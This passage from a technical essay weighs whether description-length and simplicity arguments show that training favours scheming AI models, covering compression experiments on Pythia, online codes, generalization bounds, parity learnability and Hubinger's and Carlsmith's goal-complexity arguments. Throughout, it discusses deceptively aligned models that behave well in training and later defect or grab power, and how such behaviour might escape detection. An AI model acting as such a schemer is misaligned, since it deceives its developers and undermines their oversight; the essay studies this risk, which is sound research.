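In the proof, the sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution the network can express lies within ε of one on the list. A finer list describes the data better, but its entries have less volume and so get longer codewords. An error of ε per example adds about nε to the message, so the best ε is proportional to 1/n. The volume at that tolerance shrinks like n^−λ, so the codeword grows like λ log n.

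With λ = 100 and a million examples, the leading term is about 2,000 bits. A network with a million weights and an isolated minimum would have λ = 500,000, and the term would be about 10 million bits.

A less formal argument gives the number of bits per weight. If we round d weights to a grid with spacing h, each cell of the grid has volume h^d. For the rounded network to stay within the tolerance, a cell should be no larger than the low-error region, whose volume is about ε^λ. Solving for h gives

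bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

For a network with a million weights, λ = 200,000 and ε = 1/1024, the formula gives 0.2 × 10 = 2 bits per weight, or 2 million bits in all. If the minimum were isolated, the formula would give 5 bits per weight.

A cell with the right volume may still have the wrong shape. In the two-parameter valley with error x², the region within ε = 0.0001 is a long strip that extends 0.01 to either side of x = 0. A square cell of the same area is 0.2 wide, so rounding could move x by up to 0.1 and raise the error to 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. A uniform grid can therefore need more bits than the formula gives.

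### The Pythia experiments

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, using copies saved at many points in training. They rounded the weights to about n evenly spaced values, choosing the range that kept the loss lowest, and found the smallest n that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They chose 0.5 because the curves of loss against n bent sharply there. This tolerance is generous, because in the usual units a rise of 0.5 divides the probability the model assigns to the correct next token by about 1.6, on a geometric average.

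For each model, the smallest n increased linearly with the estimated λ over a large part of training, with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fits leave out some of the saved copies. Other tolerances gave similar curves.

The agreement with the theory is less exact than the R² suggests. The formula makes the number of bits, log₂ n, proportional to λ, but the linear fits use n itself. Both n and λ also tend to rise during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily together will correlate strongly. To show that λ predicts which of two solutions is more compressible, one would have to compare networks with the same loss at the same stage of training.

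The results also varied with the compression scheme. Low-rank factorization gave a similar trend, though it levelled off late in training for the largest model. Pruning attention heads gave loss curves too irregular to compare with λ.

A bigger problem is that the estimates of λ are only in the hundreds, for models with millions to billions of weights. With λ = 300, 6.9 billion weights and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 300 bits for the whole model, about the size of 38 characters of text. The formula omits terms that matter when ε is this large, so it shouldn't be taken literally here, but Urdshals and colleagues themselves list the unrealistic values as a serious problem. They add that the sampling method behind the estimates relies on conditions that don't hold for all networks, and that the results change with its settings. For that reason, they compare λ only between copies of a single model,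 with the same settings.

Assuming that examples are independent is reasonable for pretraining, where a model reads separate chunks of text. But Urdshals and colleagues say the framework doesn't yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Arguments about schemers usually concern models that have been through both.

### Send the data instead of the weights

A different kind of code, called an online or prequential code, never transmits the weights. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the labels of images they both have. She sends the first few uncompressed. Alice and Bob then train identical networks on those labels, with the same random seed, and use the predictions to encode and decode the next block of labels. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat until Bob has the full set. Bob can then train the final network himself, so the message describes the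 network as well as the labels.

Blier and Ollivier compared its length with those of other codes, in thousands of bits, on MNIST and on the CIFAR-10 photographs:

| What Alice sends | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| The labels, uncompressed | 199 | 166 |
| All weights at 32 bits | More than 8,600 | More than 428,000 |
| Pruned and quantized weights | More than 400 | More than 14,000 |
| Numbers from subspace training | More than 9.28 | More than 92.8 |
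| Weights at only the precision they need (variational code) | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Labels in an online code | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The entries marked "more than" leave out the bits for the labels. On MNIST, the pruned and quantized weights take twice as many bits as writing out all the labels, so the network looks like a worse explanation than a plain list. The online code takes about a hundredth as many bits as those weights, with a network that is at least as accurate. A description length in this range can therefore depend more on the coding method than on the solution.

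The online code also wastes bits, because a large network may overfit the first few blocks and predict the next ones badly. One of the CIFAR-10 networks needed 5,000 images before its cumulative code length fell below the uncompressed length.

People isolate the network's share of the message by subtracting the length the labels would have if Bob already had the final network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the difference as the area between the loss curve during training and its final level. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same difference but calls it a crude, non-rigorous estimate, and Qiu and colleagues point out that no one can rebuild a network from a message of that length.

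Yang and colleagues proved that, on average, the difference is at least the description length of the trained weights if the network fits its labels closely but its weights don't determine which labels it was trained on. No one can check this condition directly. The code in the theorem gives short codewords to weights that training often produces. This makes those weights simple in Carlsmith's trivial sense, so the theorem can't explain why training produces them.

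Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training loss and test loss. Part of this correlation follows from how the difference is defined. The online code measures the network's loss on each block before training on it, so, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* notes, these losses are in effect estimates of test loss. The difference is therefore close to a sum of gaps between training and test loss, measured on smaller training sets.

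For language models, the online code is too long to be useful because it has to encode every token of the training text, including the parts no network could predict. Qiu and colleagues found that for a network of 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens, the code was longer than the weights written out at 32 bits each.

Their alternative uses two networks, a student and a teacher that has trained on real data. The student generates a long list of random batches of text, the teacher picks one, and the student trains on it. The receiver has the same student and random seed and can generate the same list, so the sender transmits only the position of the chosen batch. If the teacher gives the batch 1,000 times the probability that the student gives it, the position takes about 10 bits plus a small overhead. If both give it the same probability, the position takes only the overhead.

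This code takes about 1 bit per weight for language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio. When Qiu and colleagues held the loss fixed and increased the number of weights a hundredfold, the code got shorter. By this measure, the larger network found a simpler solution, which counting weights would not reveal.

The method has limits as a measurement. It describes the student, which is only an imitation of the teacher, and it requires running the whole training process, so one can't apply it to a finished set of weights. The length also only grows during training, even if the network forgets some of what it learned. (Sending the messages would take impractically long, so the researchers calculated their length without sending them.)

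### From short codes to guarantees

A short description also limits how badly a network can do on new data. Let L be the length in bits of a network's code, with the coding scheme fixed before anyone sees the data, and n the number of independent training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

MNIST has 60,000 training examples. With δ = 0.05 and the 9,280 bits from subspace training, the second term is 0.23, so the network's error on new digits is at most 23 percentage points above its training error. With 400,000 bits for pruned and quantized weights, the term is 1.52, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

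Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, applied the same idea to networks that can be compressed to q weights with r possible values each. Their bound has a term proportional to √(q log r / m), where m is the number of examples. They stress that the guarantee covers the compressed network, not the original. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021), in *Compression Implies Generalization*, extended Arora and colleagues' bounds to the original network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) notes that later bounds for language models still cover only the quantized or compressed version.

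For language models, the first bounds that guaranteed anything treated each document as one example. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), these required compressing the model more than 100-fold, which crippled its performance. Later bounds count tokens instead. The one that Qiu and colleagues use limits the rise in loss to

C · ln V + (Σ + √2) · √C,

where V is the size of the vocabulary, Σ measures how much the loss varies, and C is about L · ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens. With 20 tokens per weight, a vocabulary of 50,257 and Σ left out, a code of 4 bits per weight limits the rise to about 2.0 and a code of 1 bit per weight to about 0.64. Guessing uniformly would give a loss of 10.8, so both figures mean something, and the second is much more informative. Qiu and colleagues report that their bound beats an idealised 4-bit quantization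 that loses no accuracy, and that it tightens as models grow, because the number of bits per weight falls.

All these guarantees are about average loss on new data from the same source as the training data, so they don't cover a model whose inputs come from a different source after deployment.

### Behaviour that the data rarely elicit

Averaging the loss over tokens can mislead claims about goals. Suppose a network behaves in a special way on one token in a million, and compression destroys this behaviour, raising the loss on those tokens by 10. The average loss rises by only 0.00001, one fifty-thousandth of the tolerance in the Pythia experiments. At that tolerance, compression could destroy a behaviour that affects nearly 5 percent of tokens and still pass. The recorded number could be the same whether compression destroyed the behaviour or left it intact.

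Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that lossy compression is always relative to a loss and a data set, and that these determine which capabilities the compressed network keeps. But they recorded only the average loss in their experiments, so we can't tell which rare behaviours the compressed networks kept.

The same gap appears in the theory. Arora and colleagues call a classifier compressible if a shorter one gives nearly the same outputs on every training input. The definition doesn't restrict the shorter classifier's outputs on other inputs. They also describe a low-rank scheme whose guarantee covers other inputs too, but it compresses much less because it must assume that later layers amplify every error as much as they can. In practice, when the researchers added noise at one layer of a trained 19-layer image network, its effect faded quickly in the layers above. This damping makes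 strong compression possible, but they measured it on data like the training set and left open whether it extends to all inputs.

If a schemer and an aligned model give the same outputs on all the data, compressing the schemer may produce another schemer or something like the aligned model. The size of the compressed file is an upper bound on the description length of some network with a low loss, but we don't know which kind. The "poisoned" networks, which failed on held-out examples, were close in parameter space to good ones, so rounding the parameters might move a network from one kind to the other. The experiments on the poisoned networks didn't test this.

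The online code doesn't have this problem, since Bob rebuilds the exact network, including its rare behaviour. But the code's length depends only on how well the network predicts the data during training. Two training runs that predict equally well have codes of equal length, even if one ends in a schemer and the other in an aligned model. If the runs differ only in their random seed, specifying a schemer takes only the bits needed to pick out a suitable seed, and the number of bits depends on how often training produces schemers.

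Compression is also too coarse to measure the differences that matter here. In a model with 6.9 billion weights, going from 16 to 18 possible values per weight adds about 0.17 bits to each, or more than a billion bits in total. Carlsmith estimates that a schemer's goal might save at most 50 bits.

A skill can take very few bits to describe compared with the whole network. Urdshals and colleagues cite a finding that adjusting 200 numbers is enough to fine-tune a language model of 335 million weights to within 90 percent of its full performance on a task. At 32 bits each, those numbers take 6,400 bits, while the model takes more than a billion at 4 bits per weight, so the change would hardly affect a measurement of the whole network.

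This suggests a more sensitive test that starts from one shared network and finds the smallest change that produces each of the two behaviours, so that the shared part doesn't affect the comparison. The loss would have to be computed on inputs where the behaviours differ, which for a schemer means first finding or constructing inputs on which it stops behaving well.

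## Check whether training can find the short solution

A compiler wrote an 870-bit parity solution into a transformer. Training from random weights did not find this solution, even though it scored better on the description-length objective than the result of training. Training can therefore fail to find a solution even when it is short in a suitable language, fits within the network's limits and scores well on the objective. A harder version of parity shows why this happens.

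### Parity over a hidden subset

Someone secretly picks a subset of the d input bits. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are 1, and the learner sees only random inputs with their answers. For d = 30, the Python expression `bin(x&m).count('1')%2` computes the answer from the input x and a mask m that marks the chosen bits. The expression takes 168 bits and the mask 30, so K is at most about 200 bits, while the truth table has more than a billion rows.

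Linear algebra finds the subset easily. Suppose d = 3, and let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be 1 for the chosen bits and 0 for the others. If the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have answers 1, 1 and 0, then, with sums taken as remainders after division by 2:

- v₁ + v₂ = 1
- v₂ + v₃ = 1
- v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0

The first and third equations give v₃ = 1. Then v₂ = 0 and v₁ = 1, so the subset consists of the first and third bits. For d = 30, 40 random examples determine the subset more than 99.9 percent of the time, and solving the equations takes tens of thousands of operations.

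In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained networks with one hidden layer on the same problem. The layer had 10d units, several times more than the task requires. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew. At around d = 30, the networks did no better than guessing within any reasonable training time.

### Why the gradient carries almost no signal

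The gradient is the list of slopes that tells training which way to move each parameter. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured how much it depends on which subset is the right one. For squared error, the argument has three steps:

1. The gradient at any parameter setting is the sum of two parts. One is the same for every subset. The other is the average of h(x) · g(x) over all inputs, with its sign reversed, where h(x) is the correct answer written as 1 or −1 and g(x) is the slope of the network's output with respect to the parameters.
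2. Any two different parities agree on exactly half the inputs, so they are uncorrelated. A fixed function such as a component of g can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions at once. The squares of its correlations with all 2^d parities add up to at most its own average square.
3. Averaged over all the subsets, the squared size of the second part is therefore at most G²/2^d, where G² is the average squared size of g.

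For d = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically at most G/32,768 in size. Estimating the gradient from a batch of B examples adds a random error of roughly G/√B, so the batch would need about a billion examples before the error shrank to the size of the part that depends on the subset. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help unless G grows enormously.

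The result is strong evidence about gradient descent, but it doesn't prove that SGD can't learn parities. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the subset from the gradients on a list of individual random inputs. Each of these gradients contains information about one answer, which is lost when the gradients are averaged. Linear algebra uses the answers one by one, so a single wrong answer among the equations can spoil the solution.

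*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) notes that a carefully tuned input distribution can restore the signal. Suppose each of the 30 bits is 1 only one time in 30, and the hidden subset has 15 bits. Usually no more than one or two bits are 1, so changing a chosen bit from 0 to 1 tends to change the answer from 0 to 1. Each chosen bit then has a correlation of about 0.15 with the answer, while the other bits have none. Changing the input distribution does not change the function or its shortest program.

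### Small subsets are learnable

If the hidden subset is small, gradient descent does much better. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network on parities of k bits out of n, with n at 10, 20 or 30 and k at 2, 3 or 4. They varied the batch size from 1 to 1,024, the loss function and the distribution of the starting weights. For every combination, there was a learning rate at which at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100 percent accuracy within 100,000 steps.

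The number of steps grew roughly like a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. Methods that learn from noisy averages over the examples, as gradient descent does, can't do much better, because their known lower bound also grows like n to a power proportional to k. There are 27,405 ways to choose 4 bits out of 30, but about 155 million ways to choose 15. In the experiments the exponent also got worse for larger n, so extrapolating from n = 30 probably underestimates the steps needed for longer inputs.

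Suppose a single unit takes inputs of 1 or −1 and starts with all its weights equal to 1. Barak and colleagues show that the gradient for each weight is then a correlation between a parity and the majority vote of the inputs. The parity covers k − 1 bits for a weight on a chosen bit and k + 1 bits for any other weight. With n = 31 and k = 4, the standard formula for majority gives gradients of about 0.0025 on the chosen bits and 0.0003 on the others, and a few million examples are enough to tell these apart. With k = 16, all the gradients have a size of about 0.000003, and detecting them would take on the order of 100 billion examples.

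Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs of one setting. A random search would sometimes have succeeded early, so the networks didn't find the subset by luck. The error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly, but the weights on the chosen bits had been growing all along. Volume would have been a poor guide to the training time here, because the chance that a randomly drawn network even correlates noticeably with a sparse parity shrinks exponentially with n. Drawing networks at random would therefore take far longer than SGD did.

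### Knowing the subset in advance

These lower bounds depend on the subset being unknown, so they leave open whether one fixed parity, such as the parity of all the bits, is also hard to learn. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that it is hard for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, ordinary random starting weights and gradient descent with a little random noise added at each step. Such a network can represent a parity of s bits with only s + 1 hidden units and a weight norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of at most 6s^1.5, but training takes a number of steps exponential in s to find that solution.

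The gradient is again a correlation between the parity and a weighted vote of the inputs. If the weights are equal, this correlation can be fairly large. For random weights, its average square is below 6 · e^(−s/4). The network therefore starts where the gradient is almost zero, and the added noise moves the weights at random rather than toward the equal weights that would help.

For a parity of 3,000 bits, a network of 10,000 units and noise with variance 1, their theorem implies that after as many as eight billion steps, the average product of the network's output and the correct answer is almost certainly below 10^−72. A perfect network would have an average product of 1. The theorem's constants are loose, however, so at that noise level it covers only parities of more than about 1,200 bits and doesn't explain the failures at 30 bits.

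Shoshani and Shamir stress that any such result depends on the kind of network and the training method. Earlier work proved that SGD can learn any parity if the architecture and initial weights are contrived so that the network can carry out linear algebra as it trains. In *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms*, Goel, Kakade and colleagues built a less contrived architecture that learns parities as well as Gaussian elimination does, in polynomial time.

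### Functions hidden by design

A clever enough architecture can overcome the difficulty with parity because there is an efficient method for learning it from examples. Pseudorandom functions, which are building blocks of cryptography, are meant to have no such method. Such a function takes an input and a secret key of, say, 128 bits. Anyone with the key can compute the outputs quickly, but nobody without it can feasibly distinguish them from coin tosses. The program may take a few thousand bits, plus 128 for the key, and because it runs fast, a network of moderate size can compute it.

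If a network trained on examples of such a function predicted new answers better than chance, the training run would be a feasible way to distinguish the function from coin tosses, and the cipher would be broken. So if the cipher is secure, no feasible training method can succeed, whatever the architecture or the amount of data anyone could gather. Secure pseudorandom functions have not been proven to exist, but they exist if one-way functions do.

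For gradient methods, *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* gives a more direct argument. It extends the result about parities to any class of functions that is almost pairwise independent, meaning that for a function chosen at random from the class, its output on one input reveals almost nothing about its output on another.

### Languages that need a counter or a stack

Training can also miss a short program because the network lacks the memory to run it. Reversing a string takes seven characters of Python, `x[::-1]`, but a machine that reads the string once, symbol by symbol, has to remember all of it, and for that it needs a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang and colleagues trained thousands of networks on 15 tasks, grouped by the kind of memory each task requires, and tested them on inputs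 longer than those in training. Plain recurrent networks generalised on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with memory cells, could also count. Only networks with an added stack or tape generalised on the tasks that need one. Transformers failed on most tasks, including parity.

Transformers that write out intermediate steps as extra memory have since done better on several such tasks, including parity in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Writing out the steps can also restore the gradient signal. Suppose the training text for a hidden-subset parity shows the running result after every input bit. The result flips when the current bit is 1 and in the subset, and otherwise stays the same. The network now has to learn 30 separate yes-or-no facts, each from the relationship between two bits, instead of picking one subset out of a billion.

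Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a similar change with images. Each example had k small pictures of a sloping line, and the answer was the parity of the number that sloped one way. One network was trained only on the final answer, and another was also trained on the slope in each picture. The second learned much faster with an eighth of the training steps, and the gap grew quickly with k until the first network made no progress. But the person who writes these steps or labels must already know something about the solution, such as which subset to compute the running result for.

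### Three causes of failure

A network can fail to learn a function with a short program because no setting of its weights computes it, because the settings that do are extremely rare, or because training doesn't lead to them. Pseudorandom functions are an extreme case of the third. Program length is small in every row of this table, so it would not have predicted any of these failures.

| Function and network | Cause | What would have predicted it |
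|---|---|---|
| Parity of two bits, one threshold unit | Not expressible | Volume, which is zero |
| Very distant digits of pi, one forward pass | Not expressible | Running time or circuit size |
| Reversal of long strings, plain recurrent network | Not expressible at every length | Program length in a language that matches the architecture |
| Short programs stored in a looped transformer with independently drawn weights | Expressible, but rare | Volume |
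| Parity of 15 hidden bits out of 30, ordinary network | Training can't reach it | Size of the gradient signal |
| Pseudorandom function, any network | No feasible method reaches it | Security of the cipher |

The fourth row is a prediction from Musat's partial results, and no one has tested it by training such networks.

Tiny volume and a missing path are easy to confuse, because in both cases a solution exists and training ends somewhere else. More data can separate them. For a learner that samples solutions by volume, each example rules out about half of the wrong functions, so a function that costs C bits takes about C examples to find, however small its volume is. The cost of the 30-bit parity can be estimated from the network that computes it:

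- The network has 300 hidden units, of which the solution uses at most 31. Their weights and thresholds come to 992 numbers.
- The other 269 units do no harm if their outgoing weights are close to zero, so 1,261 numbers matter in all.
- If each number is drawn uniformly between −32 and 32, an accuracy of about 23 bits per number keeps every answer right, even when all the errors add up in the worst way.

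The total is about 29,000 bits. By Bushnaq's bound, a learner that averages over all parameter settings by volume would lose at most that many bits over any number of examples. After a million examples, its average loss would be at most 0.03 bits per answer, compared with 1 bit for guessing, so it would learn the hidden parity. Gradient descent doesn't, so it fails because of the path it takes through parameter space, and training on this task isn't close to sampling by volume.

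Of the measures covered so far, formula length comes nearest to predicting which parities are learnable. Written as an OR of ANDs, a parity of 4 bits takes 32 literals and one of 15 bits takes 245,760. But the majority vote of 31 bits needs about 300 million ANDs in the same form, and a single unit learns it easily. A better guide to the difficulty of a parity is the number of bits a partial solution must combine before it does better than chance, which describes the path to the function as much as the function itself.

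### The reply that deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction predicts by averaging over all programs that fit the data, weighted by Solomonoff's prior. In a talk, Lucius Bushnaq suggested that fitting a large network by local steps might roughly approximate this with little compute, since free parameters play the role of a program's unused bits. Bushnaq, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss the objections in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*. Kaarel points out that linear algebra easily finds the hidden subset, while a network struggles to learn it. Dmitry argues that which solutions SGD can find matters even more than which ones take up the most volume.

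Bushnaq replies that an approximate preference for short programs can survive such failures. He argues that local steps can still lead far over time, because a mind can learn rules for choosing what to think about next, and those rules may eventually include formal logic. Similarly, Dmitry says a network that understands language and logic could solve parity by a longer route, though it wouldn't reach the solution with the most volume. Bushnaq also agrees that what SGD can find plays a massive part in what networks learn, and he calls his slides a simplified first story.

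How well the reply holds up depends on what "approximate" means:

- **As a guarantee for each function, it fails.** Solomonoff induction loses at most about K bits in total, plus a constant for the choice of machine. For the hidden parity, K is about 200. A network that is still guessing after a million examples has lost a million bits.
- **As an average over random programs, it could be true.** A random program begins with the 168-bit parity expression with probability 2^−168, so failing on every hidden parity would hardly affect the average. But the average says very little about any function chosen in advance.
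- **As a claim about what training does find, it has some support.** The seven-bit experiments found that learned functions tend to be simple. Like the coding bound for networks, which limits volume only from above, this permits many simple functions that training almost never produces.

I think only the third version is worth keeping. At least for small networks, it lets us infer that a solution found by training is probably fairly simple, but not that training will find a given simple solution. Predictions about untrained systems usually need the second inference.

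### What a path looks like

*The subset parity learning problem*, an online post about these results, includes a comment that each stage of a network's training should correspond to a simple modification of the circuit it already has. Modular addition fits this description. With only one of its circles, Zhong and colleagues' network still got 32.8 percent of the sums right, compared with 1.7 percent for guessing among 59 answers. A network that has learned one circle therefore already does better than guessing, and it can add the next one separately. In a parity, by contrast, a solution with 14 of the 15 hidden bits right does no better than a coin toss.

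Anyone who predicts that training will produce a particular short solution should therefore describe the partial solutions on the way to it and estimate how much each one lowers the loss on the actual training data. This description can be checked on a small network. The first step is to set the weights to the short solution by hand and continue training. If training moves the network away from the solution, the objective or the training method doesn't favour it even once it has been found. If the network keeps the solution, the next step is to train again from random weights with several times more data and time. If the solution still doesn't appear, the last step is to add labels for the intermediate steps. If the network learns the solution with those labels, training had lacked a path to it, and anyone predicting the solution has to explain why ordinary training data would provide one.

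## Decide whether a goal has a complexity of its own

The measures so far apply to a function or to a whole network. An argument that a schemer has a simpler goal than an aligned model needs something narrower, because it gives a length to one part of what the network has learned. Evan Hubinger set out the best-known version of that step in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*

Hubinger splits a model into a world model, which represents how things are, an optimization procedure, which works out how to achieve things, and a goal. The complexity of the model is then

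C(model) = C(world model) + C(optimization procedure) + C(goal).

Hubinger compares three kinds of model that behave equally well in training. An internally aligned model has the developers' objective written into it, a corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to whatever the developers want, and a deceptively aligned model is a schemer. All three have to understand the world and solve hard tasks, so Hubinger takes their world models and optimization procedures to be essentially the same and compares their goals. The aligned models need either the full objective or a pointer that picks it out correctly, and both get longer as the objective gets more complicated. The schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal, perhaps collecting gold coins, so the length of its goal stays fixed.

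Hubinger doesn't expect real models to be this tidy. He is also unsure how large the schemer's advantage is. He thinks developers could perhaps overcome an advantage of 10 bits, but 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training.

The subtraction works if the goal is a separate piece, if the description lengths of the pieces add, and if everything else is equal. The last condition is hard to meet. If the world model takes a billion bits, a difference of one part in 20 million between two world models is 50 bits, which is Carlsmith's upper estimate of what a schemer's goal would save.

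### What a goal adds to a world model

Costs add up only when the pieces share nothing. The expression `bin(x&m).count('1')%2`, which computes the parity of a hidden subset, takes 168 bits. If we replace `%2` with `>7`, it tests whether more than seven of the chosen bits are 1, and again takes 168 bits. Two separate programs would take 336 bits, but one program can count once and use the result twice:

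```
s=bin(x&m).count('1');s%2;s>7
```

This takes 232 bits. The second test takes 168 bits alone but adds only 64 bits to a program that already contains the first, and the program doesn't assign the shared count to either test. Parameters in a neural network can also serve several functions at once.

For Kolmogorov complexity, the correct sum for a world model W and a goal G is

K(W, G) ≈ K(W) + K(G | W),

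where K(G | W) is the length of the shortest program that produces G when W is available. Even this holds only up to a term that grows with the logarithm of the lengths. For a billion bits the logarithm is about 30, so the correction could be as large as the difference between two goals.

Carlsmith shows how much the condition "when W is available" matters. He estimates that a trillion-parameter model uses at most about a million parameters to represent a concept such as honesty. But a schemer needs those parameters too, since it has to understand honesty to pass for honest. The relevant quantity is therefore the number of extra parameters a model needs to pursue a concept it already has. Carlsmith thinks this number may be extremely small, because training could reuse the parameters that represent the concept. For example, the concept of pleasure may take fewer parameters than *wabi-sabi*,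 the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. But once a model has both concepts, pursuing *wabi-sabi* doesn't obviously take more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

If a goal is only a pointer, its length is the length of an address. A reader's comment on Hubinger's talk uses this point to challenge his ranking. To plan for good results in training, the schemer needs a full specification of the training objective in its world model and some way to refer to it. An aligned model could use the same reference as its goal. We would then be comparing two short addresses, and the complexity of the objective would not affect the comparison.

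Which address is shorter depends on how the model stores its concepts. An efficient code gives shorter addresses to items that are used more often. If a model looks up "what the user wants" one time in 16 and "gold coins" one time in a million, the first address takes 4 bits and the second takes about 20. "What the user wants" then has the shorter address, although it is the more complicated goal. Carlsmith makes a similar point about salience. If a goal is easier to pursue because it was prominent in training, the intended goal benefits as well.

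A weaker form of Hubinger's argument still holds, because a pointer also has to be accurate. He gives the example of a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. The rule is short, but it fails if a human raised the duckling. Suppose a thousand stored concepts resemble the intended one. Picking out the right one takes about 10 more bits than accepting any of them. A schemer doesn't need those bits, because many long-term goals would lead it to behave well in training, and it can have whichever is easiest to point at. Nobody has measured how many bits this saves in a real network.

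### Whether the rest stays equal

Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, questions the assumption that a goal occupies its own slot. In a clean system, one could replace the goal in the slot and the same reasoning machinery would pursue the new one. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations set off, as when walking past a cookie jar can make someone want a cookie. He puts humans somewhere in between.

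In a messy system, values and abilities mix. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred will probably do it better, because Bob's compassion makes him hesitate and distracts him. Giving Bob Fred's goal would take much more than replacing the contents of a goal slot. Similarly, turning an aligned model into a schemer might mean changing habits and patterns of attention throughout the model.

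A schemer also has to work out when to behave and when to defect. Hubinger answers that this takes computation but not description length. The model can conclude "play along for now" on each run from knowledge it already has, so the weights don't have to store that conclusion. This works if the model already has a general reasoner that controls its actions. But a chatbot might earn most of its reward through fixed habits of being helpful. Carlsmith points out that a scheming chatbot would have to override those habits whenever its calculations favoured a grab for power. So the schemer may need a clean goal where the aligned model doesn't, in which case the aligned model has no goal slot to subtract from the schemer's.

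In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope deny that an AI has a separate slot for its goal. They reject "goal realism", the view that goals exist inside a system and explain its behaviour. They defend "goal reductionism", the view that an AI learns many heuristics for different contexts and that people attribute a goal to it to summarise the resulting behaviour. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that separating goals from abilities is inefficient, because the system must keep information that matters only for goals it doesn't have.

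Even an explicit inner objective, they argue, may not be the system's goal in any useful sense. Their example is a hospital planner that asks a language model for N plans for an operation, scores each with a classifier that predicts malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. For large N, this would produce plans that exploit errors in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than ingenious schemes to prevent lawsuits. We could infer little about that behaviour from the length of "minimise lawsuits".

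The example shows that an inner score needn't govern behaviour, but in other cases it might. In a reply to the essay, Carlsmith points to a person who buys a ticket because they want to go to New York. The person represents both the goal and how the purchase serves it, and both representations help explain the purchase. If an AI planned in this way, its goals would be more than a summary of its behaviour.

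### The best case for separable goals

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger argued that we should expect training to produce models that search for good options, since search is a fairly simple procedure that generalises well. Carlsmith adds that people can take on almost any task described to them and often succeed at the first attempt. An AI that matches them on varied tasks would need a similar reasoning engine that it can apply to one task after another.

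The number of tasks determines whether such an engine shortens the total description. Suppose a general engine takes a million bits and each goal takes 100, while a specialised policy takes 50,000 bits per task. For one task, the specialised policy is about 20 times shorter. For 21 or more tasks, the engine and its goals together are shorter than the specialised policies. Millidge's objection is therefore strongest for systems with one narrow job and weakest for general assistants.

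But a general assistant gets most of its tasks from its input. Success at them shows that the network can separate a task from the means of carrying it out, though not that its weights store a lasting goal in the same format. A tendency to follow instructions could be spread across the whole network even if each instruction is separable.

### One policy fits many goals

Even if we accept that an agent consists of a goal and a planner, its behaviour doesn't determine which goal it has, and a preference for short descriptions doesn't fix this. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents a goal as a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation. A planner p turns R into a policy π, the full rule for how the agent acts, so π = p(R).

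Imagine someone who always picks coffee over tea. They may want coffee and choose well. They may want tea and reliably choose the worst option. Or they may want nothing and have a fixed habit. We would like simplicity to favour the sensible explanation, but the proof sketch goes the other way:

1. Applying a planner to a reward takes only a short program. K(π) is therefore at most K(p, R) plus a small constant, for every pair that produces π.
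2. Given π, a short program can build a planner that ignores its reward and always returns π. We can pair this planner with a reward of zero everywhere.
3. The resulting pair is longer than any other pair that produces π by at most a small constant, even if the other pair is the true one.

Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back also adds very little to the description's length. So a goal and its opposite can appear in descriptions of nearly equal length. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a contrived programming language could avoid this result, so they claim it only for reasonable languages.

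Their argument uses only the policy. Examining the mechanism gives more evidence, since a network that stores a fixed habit differs inside from one that searches for coffee. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find technical and conceptual problems in both behavioural and mechanistic tests, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong for a network if replacing one of its components would make it competently pursue a new target in unfamiliar situations. Without such a test, however, a description length assigned to "the goal" mostly reflects how the analyst divided up the policy.

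### Comparing whole networks

The test suggested for compression doesn't require dividing the network. It looks for the smallest change to a shared network that produces each behaviour. Besides counting bits, one can measure the added weight norm, the rank of the change, and how well the change withstands noise, all at equal loss. These measurements then include any extra reasoning that a disposition requires.

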